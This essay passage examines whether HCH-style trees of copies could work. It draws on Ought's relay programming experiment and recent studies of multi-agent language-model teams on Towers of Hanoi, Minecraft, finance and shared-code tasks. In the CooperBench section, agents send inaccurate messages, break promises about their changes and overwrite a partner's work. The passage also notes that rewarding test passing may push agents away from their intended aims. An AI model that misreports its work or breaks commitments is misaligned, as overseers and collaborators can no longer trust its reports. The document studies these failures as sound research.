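In one sense, strong HCH can certainly do it. Ought notes that a tree whose copies can ask subquestions and pass on references to stored data can carry out any computation, so each copy could perform one step of a program that simulates a society. But the copies, like the person in Searle's Chinese Room, wouldn't understand what the program was doing, and we would have no reason to trust the result. For Wentworth's society to be useful, the copies have to take part in it as people, which requires memory and contact.

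### What the copies would have to remember

A small team that works together for months needs members who remember what happened last week. In Ought's scheme, each copy has 15 minutes for a task, including the time to read any notes that earlier copies left. References let a copy pass on a million records without opening them, but they don't help him understand the records.

Strong HCH works better because a copy can remember earlier messages. When one copy messages another, he gets back an answer and a reference to the second copy as he was after answering. The first copy can send his next message to that later version, who remembers the first message, or return to the earlier version and ask something else. With an hour's work per message, 2,000 messages in a row would give one copy a working year on a subject. He could learn calculus, or understand an engineering project well enough to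 choose between a new laser and a new algorithm.

Real people can't be stored and restarted like this. Ought instead stores the written workspace and gives it to a new worker each time, which loses whatever the previous worker understood but didn't write down.

Long memories would also bring back some of the problems that HCH was meant to avoid. A copy who has spent a year on lasers differs from one who has spent a year on tax law, so they may misunderstand each other as colleagues do. Each would also have a reputation to protect and a project they want to continue.

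A forum causes a different difficulty, because its contents change while copies are using it. Ought prefers stored records that never change. A copy who wants to correct one makes a new version and returns it to the copy who asked for his help. This keeps everyone's job simple, because each copy only has to return whatever is most useful to the one who called him. If copies could edit a record that distant copies were reading, as they could in a forum, it would be less clear what any of them should do. The tree could imitate a forum by collecting posts at the top and sending a new edition to everyone, but this is slow. With 20 levels below the top and an hour per level, a post from the bottom level would take 40 hours to reach the other copies on that level.

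Ought also considers letting copies revise any piece of work after it has an answer. When an answer changes, the system marks everything that relied on it as out of date. Something other than a copy then has to decide which page to work on next, because each copy sees only one page. Ought thinks going through all the pages repeatedly may be good enough in theory, although the order could matter a lot for efficiency.

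In Wentworth's society, bounties could direct this work, but the copies would need something to pay with. When the total number of calls is limited, Ought gives each copy a budget of calls to divide among his subquestions, and a bounty could consist of extra calls. Ought also describes a reference that nobody can duplicate, so whoever passes it on loses it. It is meant to let only one copy at a time talk to the outside world, but it could also serve as money. In the ideal version of HCH, though, calls are unlimited and so worth nothing. The copies would need prices only for things that remained scarce, such as the attention of the copy at the top.

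Whether this is still HCH depends partly on how loosely we use the name. Christiano himself defined a market version, in which a market predicts what a person would say after consulting that same market. Wentworth placed bureaucracies and societies at two ends of a range of similar schemes, and said he was mostly criticising the bureaucratic end.

However, we have less reason to trust a society of long-lived copies. The designers chose H because they knew him, but they don't know what he would be like after ten years among thousands of copies of himself. It would also be hard to train a model to imitate such a copy, because H can show the model what he does with a page of notes in an hour, but not what he would do after those ten years. The society would be closer to the simulated long reflection that Wentworth used as his standard, but much further from anything that iterated amplification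 could train.

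## What happened when problems were split among many people or AI copies?

Ought ran an experiment called relay programming, in which programmers worked for a few minutes each and communicated only through notes. Such an experiment is easy to set up, whereas nobody can build a society of long-lived copies. Relay programming was part of Ought's Factored Cognition project. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), the project explored whether people who don't know the big picture can answer difficult questions by each doing a small piece of the thinking.

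### The relay

Ought used puzzles in the style of Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. One participant worked on a puzzle for a few minutes and left notes in a shared document, then the next participant took over. Each turn probably lasted ten minutes, the figure a participant gave in the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a post about the experiment. Wentworth thought it was about five, but he wasn't sure.

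The person who proposed the game gave the example of finding the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes. For instance, the digits of 41,063,625, the cube of 345, can be rearranged to form two other cubes. He didn't think he would get far in ten minutes, but was 75% confident that he could solve the puzzle in five hours.

One method is to sort the digits of each cube and look for five cubes that give the same result, which takes a computer fewer than 10,000 cubes. A programmer who thinks of this could finish in one turn. Five hours is 30 turns, but it's hard to see how programmers could split the idea into 30 parts and pass them on in notes.

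Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that ten-minute turns would be nearly useless for this puzzle, because it is hard to explain an idea even to a copy of yourself who doesn't have it yet. He guessed that a relay would need more than 50 times as long as one person. If one person needs five hours, the relay would need more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. He added that he probably wasn't imagining the clever strategies people might develop. For a puzzle that takes one person 45 minutes, he thought it plausible that the fifth participant would ignore the first four, work out the answer alone, and explain the method to the people after him.

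A participant told Wentworth that something like this happened. People spent their turns trying to catch up and repeated each other's work, and the notes were mostly useless. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth said this basically matched the official write-up, and he congratulated Shah on his prediction.

The relay therefore succeeded mainly when the puzzle reached someone who could solve it alone. HCH can't succeed this way, because every turn goes to a copy of the same person. If H can solve the puzzle in ten minutes, the first copy will do so. Otherwise, a later copy probably can't solve it alone either, so the copies have to make progress through their notes.

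But a relay is a poor model of a tree, because each participant inherited the whole puzzle and nobody could send a question to someone else and wait for the answer. The participant who mentioned ten minutes also described a puzzle where dividing the work was easy. It needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that test in one turn without understanding the rest of the puzzle, so a node in a tree would have asked another node for it.

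Shah later said he would have been much more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes, even with harder puzzles. If understanding the notes takes seven minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves three minutes for new work, while a 30-minute turn leaves 23, almost eight times as much. But if harder puzzles need longer notes, a hard enough puzzle will fill even a longer turn with reading.

Wentworth thought anybody who had worked at a company would have expected the result. Others thought Ought had deliberately chosen a hard test. Shah remembered, though he didn't trust his memory, that Ought wanted to find where splitting up problems was most likely to fail. Another commenter said Ought tended to try things that would support a case for safety if they worked, rather than things that would refute the whole approach if they failed. Since Wentworth and Shah both expected the relay to go badly, its failure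 is only weak evidence about which of them is right. Repeating it with longer turns or with subquestions would have been more informative, because their predictions differ there.

### Dividing up the judging

By June 2019 Ought was also working on factored evaluation, in which people divide up the job of judging an answer instead of producing one. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, lists a presentation from that month with a demonstration.

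HCH needs this ability more than it needs programming in ten-minute turns, because unlimited copies can search for a good answer only if H can recognise one. Suppose a mechanic sends H a long argument for repairing his car. One copy checks the prices, another checks whether the mechanic's past estimates were accurate, and a third checks whether the conclusion follows from the claims. If they find no mistakes, H has some reason to accept an argument that nobody has read in full. But no copy has the job of looking for what the mechanic left out, such as a two-month wait for the gearbox.

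Ought also built several programs in which people could split up questions and pass references to each other. In 2022 Wentworth understood that Ought was still trying to make the approach work with better interfaces and some machine learning. He had asked Christiano in 2019 what he would do when the experiments failed, and Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research. By 2022, Wentworth wrote, Christiano had basically done so. (This doesn't tell us how much the experiments influenced him.)

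Language models have since made a different kind of test possible. Developers can cheaply run many identical copies of one model, and each copy can work in turns of any length. In these respects, the copies are more like the nodes of HCH than any group of people is.

### A million steps without a mistake

EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition*, which shares its title with Ought's project, reports an early test of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The test measured how often GPT-3 could evaluate nested arithmetic such as 3 × (2 + (7 − 4)), either by answering at once or by working through the expression in steps.

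| Levels of nesting | Correct at once | Correct in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Splitting the problem helped at every level, and the improvement factor grew as the expressions got longer. But one wrong step makes the final answer wrong, so the model still failed five times out of six on the longest expressions.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with such mistakes by voting on every step. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

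Each call to the model covered a single move. The model received the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The program repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then passed the new position to a fresh call.

Suppose the model is right with probability p and, in the worst case, always gives the same wrong answer when it is wrong. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

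1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the model makes one mistake in 1,000 moves, a small change in k makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required | Mistakes that survive the vote | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, which made every move correctly. In earlier experiments, even the best models working alone usually succeeded only with up to five or six disks (six disks need 63 moves) and failed almost every time with more disks.

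That comparison doesn't hold computation equal, because the earlier models did not get millions of calls. But extra calls would be of little use to a model that had to write out the whole solution each time. A model that makes one mistake per 1,000 moves would get a list of 10,000 moves entirely right about once in 22,000 attempts. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that making 10,000 moves per call instead of one would cost over 10,000 times as much. Tiny pieces work much better here, which is the opposite of the relay result.

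The Towers of Hanoi are unusually easy to divide, however. The position of the disks shows everything that matters about the previous moves, so a new call doesn't need to have seen them. Each position also has only one correct next move under the chosen strategy, so all correct votes are identical. This avoids a problem with Christiano's reliability amplification, which has trouble when 99 different answers are all good.

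Meyerson and colleagues had also chosen the size of the steps and told the model which strategy to follow. They distinguish insight, which produces a plan, from execution, which carries it out, and they tested only execution. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. In the relay, by contrast, people were stuck until somebody had the insight.

Some mistakes did recur across votes. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But over the full million moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if mistakes were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was very long or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) were wrong roughly 10% of the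 time. A node in HCH could use a similar rule and ask a fresh copy whenever an answer rambles, though a wrong answer to an ordinary question may be short and correctly formatted.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model itself decided how to split up the multiplication of large numbers. In some calls it proposed ways to divide the problem into two simpler ones, in others it voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each simpler problem. This is much closer to HCH, and they call the first results promising. But people have known good ways to divide up multiplication for centuries.

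### When the split has to come from the team

Most questions don't come with instructions for dividing them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how well teams of agents cope with a wider range of work. An agent here is a language model that takes an action, such as searching the web, reads the result, and decides what to do next. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

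- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- A coordinator divides the task among agents who report only to it.
- Agents debate with each other and have no coordinator.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets some agents talk to each other.

The table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent on five of the six sets of tasks. A change of +81% on financial analysis means the success rate rose from 35% to 63%.

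| Task | Success of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Over all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. That average hides nearly everything of interest, since teams were very good at one kind of task and very bad at another. (Some of the small differences may be chance, because each model attempted only 20 of the software tasks.)

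When Kim and colleagues looked at what the agents had done, they found that a coordinator could analyse a merger by sending one agent to read the news about regulation, another to read the company's official filings, and a third to study the effect on its operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of room to do any of them thoroughly. The researchers hadn't supplied this split, but it is obvious, and each agent could do its part without knowing what the others had found.

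In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place, and crafting it. For the same task, a team's coordinator told one agent to look up the recipe, asked another to check which blocks were available, although everyone could already see them, and left the third to make the wall. The steps in the planning tasks depend on each other, so the team spent its effort on messages about a job that one agent could have finished in three turns.

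A sensible H would not have divided that job, and HCH lets him do it himself. The tree therefore need not do worse than a single node unless H misjudges when to split. Kim and colleagues' results offer some hope that he could judge this well. Their statistical model used measurements such as the number of tools a task needs and how well one agent does on it, and it picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for guessing. But those measurements came from tasks that agents had already attempted, and the model was much less successful at predicting how well agents would do on an entirely different kind of task.

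### Were the comparisons fair?

A team with four times as many tokens as a single agent might do better just because it did more thinking. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving teams and single agents the same average number of tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns and a team with a coordinator took about 28, so if their totals were really equal, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team about 170.

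*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) criticises this comparison as too loose because it matches averages and the maximum number of rounds but describes no fixed token limit for each attempt. The paper's stricter rule counts everything that any member writes, including hidden reasoning and messages to colleagues, towards one limit.

Equal computation is the right test for a company that pays for every token, but it suits Dai's question less well, because the ideal version of HCH could give a team as many tokens as it needed. Kim and colleagues' results show that splitting the work in Minecraft used up effort without making the problem any easier, but not that teams would still fail with unlimited tokens.

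Adding agents didn't help indefinitely either. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine with two of Google's models, and the weaker model did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point in token use by teams of agents that build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while the team's total kept growing. Those figures measure only token use, so they don't show whether larger teams built better applications.

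Some of this overhead comes from everyone talking to everyone else. Nine agents who all debate one another form 36 pairs, whereas a tree with nine nodes has only eight links. A tree can therefore grow much larger before messages overwhelm it. However, two nodes who need to talk may have no direct link, as happened with the gearbox.

A coordinator can partly make up for this. Kim and colleagues counted how often agents failed to use something that they or other agents had already established. The rate was 24% for independent agents and 8% for teams with a coordinator, which also contradicted themselves less often. Comparing the answers therefore matters a great deal. In HCH the node above does this, but like any coordinator it can only use the information that reaches it.

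Kim and colleagues also estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These are estimates of the extra work that errors caused. The teams' failure rate on tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

### Two copies work on one program

The financial analysts could mostly ignore each other. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested what happens when copies can't. In each of their 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same piece of software. For example, one agent changes how a program saves images so that users can edit them later, and the other adds backups to the same part of the program. The software can have both features, but in about three-quarters of the tasks their reference solutions conflict with each other.

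Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the software. The two could message each other at any time. At the end, the researchers merged their changes and ran hidden tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if every test passed. In the comparison, one agent received both features.

Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the strongest models of 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, around half the success rate of one agent that did everything. The gap was largest for tasks of medium difficulty, probably because almost any arrangement succeeds on the easiest tasks and fails on the hardest.

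This result is more serious for HCH than the failures in Minecraft, because a shortage of labour can't explain it. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take twice as many as one agent alone, and Khatua and colleagues found no improvement when they raised the limit.

Pairs that could exchange messages had fewer places where their two sets of changes directly clashed, but they did not succeed more often. Khatua and colleagues describe three reasons. Agents sent messages that were vague, inaccurate or too late to be useful. They also broke promises about what they would change and where. Finally, they had false beliefs about what their partner was doing, so they sometimes duplicated work after a warning or overwrote changes that they expected to merge cleanly.

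The last of these results counts against the expectation that copies will cooperate well because they are identical. Both agents were the same model, yet they often failed to predict each other. They had read different files and made different choices, and neither could see the other's work. Two copies of H would face the same difficulty after working on different subquestions for an hour, although H may be better than GPT-5 at asking himself what he would want to know in his partner's place.

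Dai could reply that the two agents didn't quite share an aim. Each was trying to get its own feature into the finished program, so an agent that overwrote its partner's work might still do what it had been told. Nodes in weak HCH are in a similar position, because each sees only its own subquestion. They would care about the whole result if they knew what it was, but a copy who doesn't know why someone is asking can't take the purpose into account.

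Unlike HCH, the arrangement also had no third copy that saw both features and decided how to divide them. A node above the pair could have noticed that both features changed the same part of the program and given that part to one copy. The agents were free to redivide the work or negotiate over who would change which lines. Khatua and colleagues say that the agents rarely did this, but that it often led to success.

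The next table sets these experiments side by side.

| Task | Who chose the split | Team compared with one agent | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | The researchers | Far better | The team had much more |
| Financial analysis with a coordinator | The coordinator | 81% better | Roughly equal |
| Minecraft with a coordinator | The coordinator | 50% worse | Roughly equal |
| Two features in one program | The researchers, but the agents could change it | About 50% worse | The pair could take more actions |

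Teams did well when each part of the work needed little knowledge of the others, whoever had chosen the parts. The engineer who worked on lasers observed the same thing about people. Supplying a split in advance is not enough, since the researchers supplied one for the two features and it made things worse. It is also not always necessary, because the coordinator found a good split for the financial tasks.

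Automatic tests made all these results easy to score, but the tests were hidden from the agents, who couldn't use them to find their mistakes. If the pairs could have run the tests on the merged program, they might have fixed many of their conflicts by trying again. A tree with free labour could retry as many times as necessary, but it would have no such tests for a question like whether to repair the car.

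### Failure without rivalry

These teams also provide some evidence about whether groups fail when nobody is competing for credit. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks and found that teams often did hardly any better than single agents. Six experts helped read the records and classify the failures.

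*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure, which fall into three categories. About 42% of failures came from the task specification or the team's design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% happened because agents made conflicting assumptions or didn't pass on what others needed to know. In the remaining 21%, the team checked its work badly or stopped at the wrong time.

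None of these groups involves an agent that claims too much credit or protects its position. This supports Wentworth's view that a team can fail in many of the ways a bureaucracy does without any office politics. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly attributes many failures to unreliable agents, and some others to agents that competently pursue their own goals. It also notes that teams of models often fail in the same ways as human teams, but may do so more often because models think differently from people.

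That last point limits how much Wentworth can conclude. A person who reads "stop when you have finished" usually knows roughly when that is, while a model may continue for another 50 turns. Some failures in the largest group would probably disappear if H replaced the agents. H could also write the roles and stopping rules in advance and test them. But Cemri and colleagues found that better instructions alone did not solve the problem, and that teams needed deeper changes to their structure.

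The percentages also count types of failure, which aren't always the causes. If an agent doesn't mention a delay, we can call this a failure to share information, but the cause may be a badly worded question from the agent above. *DCFA* (2026), a later paper on tracing such failures, still lists why and how teams of agents go off course as a critical research gap. Credit assignment is hard for researchers too, even when they have a record of every message.

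A team can also lose a right answer that some of its members had. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed attempts in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds, on topics including medicine, programming, finance and ethics. In most of the failures, the agents failed to correct a mistake or agreed on the wrong answer, rather than just making a mistake in the first round. Many of these failures began when the agents first saw each other's replies. Sometimes a minority had the right answer and the discussion suppressed it.

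Pitre and colleagues looked only at failures, so their study doesn't show how often discussion corrects a team that starts out wrong. But their result makes the strict structure of weak HCH look more attractive. Copies on the same level can't see each other's answers, so one copy can't give up a correct answer because the others disagree. The node above receives every answer as first written. It may still side with the majority, unless H has decided in advance to ask why one copy disagrees before accepting the others' answer. Pitre and colleagues recommend similar measures, including better protection for minority views and a check before the team commits.

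Strong HCH loses some of this protection by letting copies exchange messages. The copies could keep the protection by writing down their answers before they talk. That rule would have worked badly for the agents adding two features to one program, because they needed to talk before they wrote anything.

### Copies of a model and copies of H

The agents in a GPT-5 team are identical, like the members of HCH, but they are not copies of one trusted person. GPT-5 has read far more law and medicine than any H could, so it is less likely to be in the position of the business owner who doesn't know how to write a contract. But it may be much worse than H at keeping a promise for an hour or noticing that a colleague has misunderstood. Careful people would therefore probably each know less than the agents in these experiments and coordinate better.

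We also can't assume that copies of a model have the same aims. Developers train models to follow instructions, and the agents in a team get different instructions. An agent told to finish quickly and one told to be thorough have different aims, as far as anyone can tell from their behaviour. H, by contrast, would bring the same concern for malaria or for his car to every node, whatever the question was. Dai's argument depends on that concern, and none of these experiments tests it.

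The models' labour was cheap but far from unlimited. Apart from the Towers of Hanoi, the teams in these comparisons mostly had fewer than ten members. No team assigned a thousand copies to merging answers or 99% of its members to looking for mistakes. The Towers of Hanoi used over a million calls, but nearly all of them formed a chain, each continuing from the last, with no copy above them that had to combine different kinds of answer.

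Newer models may also coordinate better than those of 2025. Khatua and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to cooperate by rewarding pairs that succeed. This might reduce broken promises. But it would reward whatever passes the tests, so the agents would imitate H less closely, and developers would have to check again what the agents were trying to achieve.

Kim and colleagues found a different reason why better models may not lead to better teams. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents usually made the results worse. A stronger model exceeds that rate on more sets of tasks, so adding agents helps it less often. The most relevant tasks for HCH are those that a single copy can hardly ever do. Financial analysis was one of these for the weaker models. Teams did very well on it, but the work was easy to divide into separate parts.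 A hard problem whose parts depend on each other would be a better test of the engineer's objection, especially with no limit on the number of copies.
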